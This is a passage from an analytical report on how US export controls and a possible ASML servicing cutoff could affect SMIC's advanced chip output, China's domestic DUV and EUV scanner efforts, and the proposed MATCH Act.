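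@lithos_graphein thinks a cutoff would help China in the long run. ASML currently controls the parts and service contracts for its machines. If it stopped servicing them, a Chinese toolmaker could take over maintenance, examine the scanners part by part and get the machine data that ASML uses to improve its designs. If that happened, Chinese maintenance should improve with practice, and output might fall at first and then partly recover.

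### What happened when American engineers left

The nearest precedent is the withdrawal of American toolmakers in October 2022. According to McGuire, SMIC South lost their maintenance but kept operating, expanded capacity and improved yields. The first phone with an N+2 processor went on sale ten months after the engineers left. A factory that depends on advanced etching, deposition and inspection machines can therefore run for years without official support from their makers.

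McGuire himself, however, credits SMIC's progress to the tools and maintenance it still received from companies in allied countries. Non-American toolmakers' sales to restricted factories were only slightly lower in early 2025 than in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. SMIC could replace some American etchers with Japanese ones, but it has no comparable substitute for an ASML scanner.

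The American cutoff was also incomplete, because toolmakers could still ship some equipment from factories abroad until December 2024. SMIC may therefore have been short of American parts for closer to two years than four.

Inspection tools are probably the best comparison with scanners, because China has few alternatives to those made by the American company KLA. SMIC must have kept its KLA machines working, bought parts indirectly or found ways to inspect wafers with fewer tools. Any of these would be evidence against a sudden collapse in production if scanner servicing stopped. But drifting out of calibration may do more harm in a scanner, which prints the error into the chip, than in an inspection tool, which can sometimes miss a fault without ruining the wafer.

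Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker, nearly went out of business after the United States blocked its access to American equipment in 2018. It was still setting up its first factory, so it needed new machines and help getting a process to work. SMIC already has a working process and experienced staff, so Jinhua's case is more relevant to new Chinese factories, including those in Huawei's network. A servicing ban could hurt those factories much more than SMIC's established lines.

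In early 2025, an accident during annual maintenance disrupted SMIC's production and reduced yields. Separately, the company found faults in newly installed machines. The problems lasted more than a month, and SMIC expected them to cut second-quarter revenue by up to 6 percent. Tom's Hardware's *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes* links them to the ban on American servicing, because SMIC's own engineers now do some of this work without formal training from the equipment makers.

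That explanation is plausible, but it is the reporter's inference. SMIC didn't blame the ban, and accidents also happen in factories with full support. The same article suggests another cause for the faults in the new machines. Toolmakers normally assemble and test a machine, then take it apart for shipping, but they skip these steps when a customer wants the machine quickly. Some of the new machines may also have come from inexperienced Chinese suppliers. SMIC makes mostly older chips, so the accident may not have involved its advanced lines.

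The damage was temporary, even if the absence of American engineers caused all of it. SMIC spent less on research that quarter, about $150 million instead of its usual $180–225 million, because it moved resources to fixing the new machines. Its quarterly revenue has since grown from $2.25 billion to a record $3.19 billion. Without proper servicing, SMIC might have more accidents like this, each reducing output by a few percent, but its average output might fall only modestly.

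### Two cases for 60,000 wafers a month

The following two cases show how the speed of the decline affects output. Both begin with scanners that support 60,000 advanced wafers a month, or 720,000 a year. Output then falls in a straight line over twelve months, to zero in the steep case and by 15 percent in the gradual case. The second-year figures assume that output stays at the level it has reached by then.

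| | Steep case | Gradual case |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month after one year | 0 | 51,000 |
| Average monthly loss in the first year | 30,000 | 4,500 |
| Wafers lost in the first year | 360,000 | 54,000 |
| Share of the first year's output | 50% | 7.5% |
| Wafers lost in the second year | 720,000 | 108,000 |

First-year losses differ almost sevenfold between the two cases. Neither is a forecast, but one can work out what would have to go wrong in each.

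A single missing part could produce the steep case. Suppose every scanner needs a part that lasts a year, the installed parts' ages are evenly spread, and nobody has spares or substitutes. About a twelfth of the original scanners would then stop each month, and all of them would have stopped after a year. A laser chamber could be such a part. But if each factory held one spare per scanner, the decline would start a year later.

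Longer repairs alone could cause the gradual case. If scanners are normally available for production 85 percent of the time, a 15 percent loss of output would mean availability falling to about 72 percent, with each scanner out of use for roughly three more hours a day. That is a lot for a factory whose machines are meant to run around the clock, but it is far from a shutdown.

Lower yields could do as much damage even if the number of wafers stayed the same. If worse overlay cut the yield of Ascend 950 dies from 35 to 30 percent, Huawei would lose a seventh of its working dies. SMIC could limit this loss by moving worn scanners to less demanding layers.

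China could also sacrifice other production to sustain advanced logic. In the earlier example, 60,000 wafers a month required 29 of the estimated 350 scanners. If the 350 began failing at the steep rate, 29 would still be working after eleven months. In theory, China could use those for advanced logic and keep advanced logic output at 60,000 wafers a month until then.

Many of the 350 scanners aren't accurate enough for the hardest layers. Moving one also takes skilled people to dismantle, reinstall and calibrate it, and those people would be busy. Stripping memory factories could worsen Huawei's memory shortage. But a government that prioritized AI chips would still have many machines and parts to use.

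The gradual case is the better guide to the first year. SMIC kept operating after American engineers left, ASML's local staff would probably stay in China, and chipmakers have had years of warning in which to buy parts. The 15 percent figure is an assumption, and losses on N+3 could be higher because that process leaves less room for error. The steep case becomes more plausible in the second or third year if a ban covers lasers and other parts and Chinese replacements don't work well. Servicing matters more over longer periods. CNAS says servicing could extend the machines' lives to 30 years, and the American Enterprise Institute says it could keep the fleet going indefinitely.

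### How to tell which is happening

| Sign | Steep decline | Gradual decline | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | Drops sharply within months, first on N+3 | Slips by a few points | New process or new machines |
| Delivery times | Huawei cancels orders or delays several products | Orders take some weeks longer | Shortage of memory or packaging |
| Imports of parts | Buyers pay extreme prices for used scanners to strip | Steady purchases through other countries | Stockpiling, smuggling |
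| Company statements | SMIC reports idle lines and cuts its forecasts | SMIC reports higher repair costs | Accidents, weak demand |

SMIC's total output would be a poor guide to the loss of advanced production. The company's total capacity is equivalent to about 490,000 wafers a month, measured in 300 mm wafers. Halfway through the steep case, it would have lost 30,000 advanced wafers a month, or 6 percent of the total. After a full year of the gradual case, it would have lost less than 2 percent, which ordinary expansion elsewhere in the company could easily offset. A ban that also covered SMIC's older lines would have a more visible effect on total output.

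Customs figures are easy to misread, because imports of scanner parts would probably surge before a ban and fall after it whether or not the machines were failing. Prices for used scanners and laser parts would be better evidence, because a factory with an ample stockpile has no reason to pay several times the normal price.

A drop in yield would be the earliest warning, but SMIC doesn't publish its yields. Outsiders could look for indirect evidence in new Ascend chips, such as a growing number of disabled cores or a return to N+2 for a product planned on N+3. Huawei's sales would fall much later, because accelerators take months to make and Huawei could keep shipping from stock after SMIC's output began to fall.

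## When Chinese-made machines could take over

If China loses access to ASML's scanners or servicing, it will eventually have to rely on its own scanners. Chinese factories are testing a few Chinese-made immersion scanners, which resemble an ASML model from about 2009. The country's EUV prototype produces light but has not made a working chip.

### From prototype to fleet

A new type of scanner passes through roughly six stages:

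1. Engineers build a prototype that produces light and moves wafers.
2. The prototype exposes its first wafers and eventually produces a working chip.
3. A chipmaker tests the machine in its own factory.
4. The chipmaker gets an acceptable yield from it, at a useful speed and without constant breakdowns.
5. The toolmaker builds the machine in volume.
6. Chipmakers run enough of the machines to change the country's output.

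The later stages can take much longer than the first. ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration machines between 2006 and 2008, but chipmakers didn't use its EUV machines in commercial production until 2019, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

| Chinese project | Latest reported position | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| SMEE immersion scanner | Final customer validation, by the company's account | 3, unconfirmed |
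| Yuliangsheng immersion scanner | In tests at SMIC and Huawei | 3 |
| Aishengna immersion scanner | First five machines delivered | 3, with small-scale production under way |
| Shenzhen EUV machine | Produces EUV light, no working chips | 1 |
| Langdao Silex EUV light source | 15-watt prototype | One component only |

The most common error in news about these projects is treating a prototype as production capacity. StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors* opens by describing the EUV prototype as able to produce advanced chips, but later reports that the machine has not yet produced a working one. Reports of "mass production" in July 2026 referred to about five immersion scanners, while ASML ships about 130 a year.

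Companies and officials also have reasons to publicize early results. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), South Korean professor Kim Hyung-joon says state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and attract funding. Another South Korean professor, EUV specialist Ahn Jin-ho, thinks China may want to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. He recalls the excitement a few years ago over a Chinese DUV machine that, as far as he knows, no factory has used in mass production.

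### The immersion DUV machines

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, has had little success with advanced scanners. It said in May 2025 that a dry scanner for 90 nm-class chips had entered mass production, but AI Futures Project describes sales of that machine as negligible.

SMEE's 28 nm-class immersion scanner has prompted several false alarms. In December 2023 a shareholder announced that SMEE had built one, then deleted the post. Two years later, a government order for an SMEE machine with a similar model number revived the rumor. TrendForce's *China’s SMEE Reportedly Wins RMB 110M Lithography Tool Contract Amid Domestic Push* (2025) explains that the machine was much simpler, using 248 nm light and probably no water. Its overlay error is 15 nm, at least six times that of ASML's 1980 series.

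In 2026 SMEE said the immersion scanner was in the final stage of customer validation, according to a post cited in TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, from August, says no factory has ever deployed the scanner. Given SMEE's record, its claim needs confirmation from a customer.

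The evidence is better for the scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company that grew out of the toolmaker SiCarrier. SMIC has been testing it since September 2025, and Huawei is testing it on its own lines. The *Financial Times* compared it to ASML's NXT:1950i, which dates from 2008 or 2009. Yuliangsheng may have delivered three machines by late 2025, but nobody has confirmed this.

In July 2026, The Information reported that a state-backed company had begun series production of immersion scanners and planned to build about five in 2026 and twenty in 2027. Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, which has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Reuters' source expected the machine to need further testing.

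Reports on deliveries are inconsistent. The Straits Times said on July 29 that deliveries to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were still to come. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines. By September, according to the *Financial Times*, SMIC had bought Yuliangsheng machines and was testing them. At least some scanners have therefore reached customers, but there are no public figures for their speed, overlay or yield.

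The *Financial Times* also reported a higher target of 12 Yuliangsheng machines by the end of 2026. Aishengna now includes Yuliangsheng's team and shares its address, so the 12 probably include Aishengna's five.

### Imported parts

The Chinese scanners still depend on Japan for some critical parts, and late deliveries from Chinese suppliers have slowed production this year, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026). A new export rule could therefore delay the Chinese machines as well as block imported ones.

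The projection lens may be the most serious dependence. It must focus a pattern across the whole exposure area with almost no distortion, because any distortion adds to overlay error. Yuliangsheng reportedly uses lenses from Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the *Financial Times* account, whose sources say such lenses could come from the secondhand market.

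Lenses taken from existing scanners would be a poor basis for a large fleet of Chinese-made machines. A lens from a scanner dismantled abroad could give China an additional machine, but a lens from a scanner already in China would only replace one machine with another. Huawei has invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, a possible Chinese lens supplier, and in the laser maker RSLaser.

Huawei also helps persuade factories to test the machines. A factory risks ruining wafers when it tries an unproven scanner, but the toolmaker needs data from those wafers to improve the scanner. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, describes Huawei's role as project management across thousands of suppliers and customers.

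A government rule now requires new factory capacity to use at least half Chinese equipment. Tom's Hardware argues that this guarantees the new scanners a market, but a factory could probably meet the requirement with Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning machines and still buy its scanners from ASML.

### Why a scanner rated for 28 nm may not make 7 nm chips

A scanner rated for 28 nm can print the finest layers of a 28 nm-class chip in one exposure. ASML's 1980 series has about the same resolution and makes 7 nm-class chips by multi-patterning. The Yuliangsheng scanner could in principle do the same, as Heise's *7 nanometers* reports, but it would need much better overlay than 28 nm chips require.

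In a hypothetical example, a scanner's overlay errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 nm. About one exposure in 16,000 fails if a layer on a 28 nm-class chip tolerates an error of 10 nm, but about one in 22 fails if a layer on a 7 nm-class chip tolerates only 5 nm. With 30 layers that tolerate only 5 nm, about a quarter of the dies would have every layer correctly aligned. A factory that finds a bad exposure before etching can strip off the light-sensitive film and repeat the exposure, but that uses more scanner time.

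JP Morgan analysts quoted by The Straits Times said the test for high-volume manufacturing is "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs". A scanner that makes a few good 7 nm-class wafers under close supervision could still be too slow or unreliable for high-volume production.

Reports differ on whether SMIC has tried to make advanced chips with the Yuliangsheng machine. Techzine's *Huawei leads China’s development of an ASML alternative* says SMIC is using it with multi-patterning to make 7 nm-level chips. TrendForce, drawing on the same *Financial Times* report, says the current tests are on less complex chips. SMIC may have exposed a few advanced test wafers, but simpler chips are a more natural place to start.

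### What twenty scanners would add

In the earlier example, an imported scanner supported about 2,070 advanced wafers a month. A Chinese machine half as productive would support about 1,035. Twenty such machines would add roughly 20,000 wafers a month if their overlay were good enough for 7 nm-class work. That is almost half of the 45,000 a month that Patel and colleagues estimated for SMIC at the end of 2025.

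Even if the Chinese-made machines' overlay were too poor for advanced chips, twenty of them could take over 28 nm-class work from ten ASML scanners, which SMIC could then move to advanced chips. This would again add about 20,000 wafers a month, if those ten scanners had good enough overlay and SMIC had enough other equipment.

SMIC is unlikely to get all twenty, because Hua Hong and CXMT are also due to receive machines. If SMIC got a third of them, it would gain about 7,000 wafers a month. Machines sent to CXMT could still help Huawei by increasing the supply of memory.

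Little of this output would arrive in 2027, because Aishengna would deliver the twenty machines over the year and factories would then have to install and test them. SMIC had the first Yuliangsheng scanner for a year and was still testing it. If the next machines took as long, most would start production in 2028.

Twenty machines a year would also fall far short of what China needs to meet its reported goal of adding 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030. That would take about 480 scanners if each were half as productive as an imported one. To build that many between 2028 and 2030, Chinese toolmakers would have to make 160 a year, more than ASML's current worldwide output.

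### The EUV prototype and its hardest parts

Reuters disclosed China's EUV prototype in December 2025. A team that included former ASML engineers finished it in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025, partly with components from older ASML machines. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that the government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

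Huawei also helps coordinate this project. In October 2026, Yu Chengdong confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no timetable, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). Chinese media had claimed in March 2025 that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026, but no primary source confirmed this.

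The light source has to be bright as well as reliable. ASML's production sources deliver roughly 600 watts, according to Tom's Hardware. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts. The startup Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt source in October 2026. Li (2026) estimates in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that it is three to five years from mass production.

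The power of its light source determines how fast a scanner can work, because each wafer needs a certain amount of light. If a machine with a 600-watt source exposes 200 wafers an hour, the same machine with a 15-watt source would expose only about 5 to 10, depending on how much of its time goes to moving wafers.

Efficiency is another obstacle. A team led by Lin Nan, a former ASML researcher, converts 3.42 percent of its laser's energy into usable EUV light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5 percent. At 3.42 percent, the laser has to supply 60 percent more energy to produce the same amount of light.

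ASML had similar trouble. A dim light source limited EUV's prospects for years, according to IEEE Spectrum's *EUV Lithography's Prospects Are Brightening*. Heise's *EUV Lithography* says EUV took so long to reach series production partly because splattering tin can contaminate the machine.

The mirrors may be even harder to copy. Only Zeiss can currently make them precisely enough, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’*. Even a very good EUV mirror absorbs about 30 percent of the light that hits it, so less than 3 percent remains after ten reflections. If each mirror reflected 65 percent instead of 70, about half as much light would reach the wafer. Small errors in a mirror's shape also blur or shift the pattern.

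The wafer stage has to work in a vacuum because air absorbs EUV light. According to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*, the stage in ASML's machines positions the wafer to within a nanometer and checks and adjusts that position 20,000 times a second. Chinese engineers can study a salvaged stage or mirror, but they also have to learn to make hundreds of them to the same standard.

Some Chinese researchers hope to avoid the tin-based source. Tsinghua University has proposed using a particle accelerator to make EUV light, but the accelerator ring would be 100 to 150 meters around and the idea remains an academic project. The accelerator also wouldn't solve the problems of mirrors and stages.

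### What the forecasts mean

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| UBS, September 2026 | Immersion DUV machines in high-volume production | 2028–2031 |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Immersion DUV in large-scale use for 7 nm-class chips | 2032–2038 |
| Chinese government target | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| Reuters' sources, December 2025 | Same | 2030 |
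| UBS, September 2026 | Viable EUV machine | Unlikely before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | EUV in large-scale use for 5 nm-class chips | 2037–2044 |

UBS based its estimate on Chinese patents for light sources and lasers, which it considers about as mature as ASML's were in 2004. Patents are limited evidence of whether a factory can run a machine all day, and these don't cover lenses or stages. UBS doubts that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years, which is a longer delay than The Next Web's headline, *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*, suggests.

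AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives later dates for immersion DUV partly because it counts only machines that chipmakers use at scale for 7 nm-class work. One of its methods treats the 2025 Yuliangsheng prototype as equivalent to a 2007 ASML machine. ASML shipped its 7 nm-capable NXT:1980Di eight years after that machine, and TSMC began 7 nm production three years later, so at the same pace China would reach the milestone between 2033 and 2036. A second method, based on how long the whole industry took to develop DUV, gives 2032 to 2038.

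The two DUV forecasts are compatible. ASML shipped its first immersion scanner in 2004 and the NXT:1950i five years later. If China took the same five years from UBS's starting point, it would have a good production machine by 2031, but not yet one suited to high-volume 7 nm-class work.

China could move faster than ASML did. It knows which approaches worked, has hired former ASML staff and can take older machines apart. ASML also had less reason to hurry, because its customers weren't ready to make 7 nm-class chips in 2007, whereas SMIC could use a suitable scanner immediately. AI may speed up software and simulation, though engineers still have to test physical parts. But ASML worked with more experienced suppliers and chipmakers, and even for DUV, Chinese companies make less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive film used.

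Chinese scanners could plausibly take over a useful share of 28 nm-class work by about 2030, which would free ASML machines for Huawei's chips. Chinese scanners are more likely to be used directly for 7 nm-class production at scale in the early or mid-2030s. A confirmed production run at SMIC, with figures for speed and yield, would justify an earlier date, but another announcement of a finished machine would not.

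Chinese-made EUV machines are much further off. In The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026), Ahn considers a one-off demonstration possible but high-volume manufacturing unlikely within a decade. On that estimate, Huawei might have to wait until the late 2030s for large numbers of EUV-made chips, even if the prototype produces a working chip in 2028, as the government hopes.

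## How much controls change the timeline

An export control delays Huawei's chips if some level of output arrives later than it otherwise would have. The delay is the gap between two dates:

*delay = date SMIC reaches an output with the control − date it would have reached it without the control*

Once a control is in force, nobody can observe when China would have reached a given output without it, so every estimate of the delay depends on a forecast. The delay also varies with the level of output. If SMIC already owns enough scanners for 60,000 advanced wafers a month, a ban on new scanners doesn't delay reaching 60,000 but could delay reaching 80,000 by years. The delay can even be negative if a control leads China to build its own machines sooner and those machines eventually more than replace the imports.

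### What an estimate has to specify

A usable estimate has to state:

- How much SMIC would have made without the control. Patel and colleagues forecast 80,000 advanced wafers a month for 2027, while Nikkei put the whole country below 20,000 in early 2026. The same ban would have very different effects on those two paths.
- When the control takes effect. Congress can pass a law many months before ASML makes its last delivery.
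- How many machines and spare parts Chinese companies have in storage.
- What they can use instead, including Chinese scanners, upgraded old ones and ASML machines that now make simpler chips.
- Whether logic dies or memory limits Huawei's output.

Published claims usually leave out most of this.

| Claim | Time given | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS: without servicing, China's scanners would degrade significantly | One year | Wafer output before and after; spare parts |
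| FDD Action: a new law could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete | "Within a few years" | What counts as obsolete; Chinese repairs and machines |
| House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman: China can't make its own chips without foreign tools | "For years to come" | Machines already in China; any quantity |
| AI Frontiers: with EUV, SMIC could have ranked second only to TSMC in advanced AI chips | None | A date; a volume; which other controls still apply |

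House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast made his claim in a committee statement. Taken literally, it is wrong, because China already has an estimated 350 immersion scanners, which a ban on new ones would not remove. He may have meant only advanced chips. FDD Action's (2026) claim is hard to test because a scanner that is no longer accurate enough for N+3 can still make 28 nm chips for years.

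Claims that controls have failed have the same gaps. In 2023, Chinese state media treated the Mate 60 Pro as proof that controls had failed, but the relevant comparison was with the phones Huawei would have sold without them. Huawei had been selling phones with 7 nm-class chips from TSMC since 2018.

### Looking back: SMIC with EUV

In July 2025, AI Frontiers argued that SMIC could have become second only to TSMC in making advanced AI chips if the Dutch government had not blocked SMIC's EUV machine. This argument depends on several premises, some much more likely to be true than others.

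SMIC would have needed many EUV machines. The export license that the Dutch government did not renew in 2019 was for one, which is enough to learn on but not to supply a large factory. ASML sold only 48 EUV systems in 2025, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026), and SMIC would have had to compete for them with TSMC, Samsung and Intel. But SMIC would have had six years to buy them, and Chinese chipmakers have not been short of money for equipment.

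The argument depends on weaker American rules as well as a different Dutch decision in 2019, because SMIC would also have had to be able to use the EUV machines. The machines contain American parts, and the American rules of 2020 and 2022 would have limited SMIC's access to those parts, to other machines and to American engineers.

Even with EUV machines, SMIC would have had to make them work at a good yield. It put a 7 nm-class chip in a phone about five years after TSMC reached mass production in that class, and neither company needed EUV, so the EUV block can't explain that gap. Samsung and Intel have both had EUV for years without catching TSMC. Second place in AI chips is a fairly low bar, though, because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced accelerators and SMIC could have come second without getting close to TSMC.

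The last premise, about customers, complicates the argument most. If the United States had not cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, Huawei would probably have kept ordering there, and SMIC would have lacked its most important customer for advanced chips. The argument works best in a world where Washington still cut Huawei off but the Dutch allowed the EUV machines to be exported. That scenario is reasonable, but it is much narrower than a world without export controls.

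On those terms the claim is plausible, but it is about rank and doesn't include the length of the delay. We can estimate that roughly if we assume that SMIC, with EUV, would have stayed five years behind TSMC. TSMC's 5 nm-class chips went on sale in 2020, so SMIC would have had something comparable in 2025. N+3 brought it partway to that level that year. N+4 should bring it closer, but Huawei's roadmap suggests that N+4 won't reach accelerators until 2028. On this estimate, the EUV block has delayed SMIC by up to three years at that level of technology.

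The delay should grow with each new generation of chips, because multi-patterning gets harder and a Chinese EUV machine is probably a decade away. The controls may already limit how many advanced chips SMIC makes more than how advanced those chips are. EUV would have saved SMIC scanner time and probably improved its yields, but SMIC publishes neither its yields nor the number of scanners it uses for advanced chips, so outsiders can't calculate how many more dies it would have made.

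### Did pressure speed China up?

Huawei says that foreign pressure has sped up China's chip industry. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that American controls on Huawei backfired.

When Chinese factories could buy any scanner from ASML, they had little reason to risk their wafers on a Chinese one. Export controls gave Chinese toolmakers customers who had to seriously consider their tools, and those customers provided test data and money. Huawei would be unlikely to back Chinese toolmakers if TSMC still made its chips. Controls on Nvidia's accelerators also gave Huawei much of its home market.

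China was already trying to make its own chipmaking equipment. SMEE, the Shanghai scanner maker, dates from 2002, long before the EUV block. Some of the effort that people attribute to controls would have happened anyway, but probably not all of it.

A better reply is that effort isn't output. Seven years after the EUV block, China's immersion scanners are still in factory tests. Chinese companies also bought much more foreign equipment in 2024 than in 2022. They would not have needed to if controls had already produced good substitutes. (The same purchases show how much the controls let through, so they don't help the case that controls worked either.)

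Huawei's commercial success is also weak evidence about the effect of equipment controls. A ban on Nvidia's chips raises demand for Huawei's Ascend chips, while a ban on lithography scanners limits how many of them SMIC can make. Huawei can benefit from both, as it did when it raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, even though China ends up with less computing power.

The two sides may be right about different dates. Suppose SMIC has capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2026 and would add 20,000 a year with imported machines. Suppose also that a ban stops this growth for two years, and that Chinese machines then add 20,000 in 2029, 40,000 in 2030 and 60,000 in 2031. Compared with continued imports, the ban would leave monthly capacity 20,000 wafers lower at the end of 2030 but 20,000 higher at the end of 2031.

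| End of year | Wafers a month without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 2027 | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| 2029 | 120,000 | 80,000 |
| 2030 | 140,000 | 120,000 |
| 2031 | 160,000 | 180,000 |

With the ban, SMIC reaches 80,000 wafers a month two years later and 120,000 one year later, but it reaches 160,000 about four months earlier. Its capacity at the end of 2031 is therefore higher with the ban. If capacity grows evenly within each year, however, SMIC makes about 1.3 million fewer wafers from 2027 to 2031 than it would without it. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how much more the next few years matter than the years after them.

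These numbers rest on optimistic assumptions about Chinese toolmakers. If a Chinese scanner is half as productive as an imported one, the toolmakers would have to supply SMIC with about 58 machines for advanced chips in 2031 alone, compared with the roughly 20 that Aishengna plans to build for all its customers in 2027. A ban could backfire in this way, but probably not before the 2030s.

### What the MATCH Act would do

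The most important new control under discussion is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would give allied governments a deadline to match American controls and direct the Commerce Department to impose them if the allies don't. Republican congressman Michael Baumgartner introduced the bill on April 2, 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*.

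Many descriptions of the act still follow its first text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), which Baumgartner softened within weeks. He made most of the changes in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which he wrote for the committee vote. In June he offered a similar version for the annual defense bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

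| | First text, April | Defense bill version, June |
|---|---|---|
| New immersion scanners for China | Denied | Presumption of denial |
| Factories under the tightest rules | Any Chinese factory making advanced chips; all those of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, Chinese toolmakers and their partners | Any Chinese factory making advanced chips; those of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC that American rules already restrict; Chinese toolmakers |
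| Servicing | License needed, and denied | License needed |
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

The rule on immersion scanners covers all of China, regardless of the machine's overlay or the buyer. This would end sales of the NXT:1980 series there. Lawmakers also want to stop Chinese chipmakers from getting machines for older factories and later moving them to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast. Existing foreign-owned factories in China are exempt.

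The June version of the act no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, but any of their factories that make advanced chips would still fall under the tightest rules. Those rules cover almost everything a factory might buy from abroad, including spare parts. They also apply to Chinese toolmakers, whose scanners still depend on Japanese parts, so the act could delay the machines meant to replace ASML's.

The servicing rule can no longer accurately be called a ban, because under the later versions a company could apply for a license and applications would no longer face a policy of denial, as Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) reported. The rule defines servicing very broadly, including remote help, software updates, training and even sharing good maintenance practice. However, one clause requires officials to certify each year that they review servicing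 applications "under the same standard", which could mean the presumption of denial that applies to exports. The effect would therefore depend on how strictly the Commerce Department reviews applications, and could range from something close to a ban to letting ASML carry on much as before.

For allies, the June version would work like this:

1. When the act becomes law, American officials immediately start asking the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers to adopt matching controls.
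2. Within 90 days, they review which machines and factories the controls should cover.
3. Within 240 days, they either certify to Congress that all the allies have complied or list those that haven't.
4. The Commerce Department then has to extend American controls to machines from the countries on the list.

The last step relies on the same kind of authority over foreign-made goods as the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which the United States used to cut Huawei off from TSMC. American rules already cover every modern scanner in principle but exempt machines from allied countries, and the Commerce Department could remove that exemption. It could also restrict components, for example by forbidding the use of Cymer's lasers in scanners for China.

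The deadline would give Chinese companies time to stockpile immersion scanners. If the president signed the June version at the end of December 2026, the 240-day deadline would fall in late August 2027, and an extension could add two months. At the 2024 rate of about 90 a year, Chinese companies would receive about 59 more scanners in 240 days. They are buying fewer now, and ASML can't build enough for all its customers. But under the earlier example's assumptions, SMIC needs only about ten more scanners to expand from 60,000 to 80,000 wafers a month, so a quarter of the 2024 rate would be enough if SMIC got most of the machines.

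### Where the bill stands

Congress had not passed the MATCH Act as of December 9, 2026. On December 8, negotiators released the text of the annual defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the bill includes the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips, and cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. The bill was due before the House Rules Committee on December 9 and would then go to both chambers for a final vote (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026).

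The negotiators may have changed the terms again. On November 28, *Roundup* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, still reported that allies would have 150 days. That figure may be left over from the first text, but if it is current, the deadline would fall in late May 2027 instead of late August.

The act could also still be delayed. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The defense bill has since come out with the act in it, so a postponement now looks less likely. If the act didn't pass by the end of the year, its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January, and Chinese companies would have longer to buy machines.

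The Dutch government objects to the act mainly on grounds of sovereignty. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it." Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act unnecessary because rules and agreements are already in place. ABC News reported that Sjoerdsma was traveling to Washington on December 9 to lobby against it. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has said that allies should agree on export restrictions by consultation.

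Sjoerdsma has also warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all, according to Quell. This looks like a worst case, since the June version seems to leave ASML free to sell simpler scanners to many Chinese factories. But it also lets American officials add to the controls any machine that China can't make in volume at comparable quality, and China buys many such machines from ASML.

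ASML publicly opposed the MATCH Act, fearing knock-on effects across the whole chip industry (Boero, 2026, *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions*). Beijing had already denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Most of the published numbers are about ASML's sales. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, which would be nearly everything ASML expects to sell in China this year. The research firm Morningstar put the figure at €5–7 billion but thought ASML could sell most of those machines to other customers. If Morningstar is right, the act would cost ASML much less than $9 billion, but China would still lose the machines. Neither figure measures how many wafers SMIC would lose.

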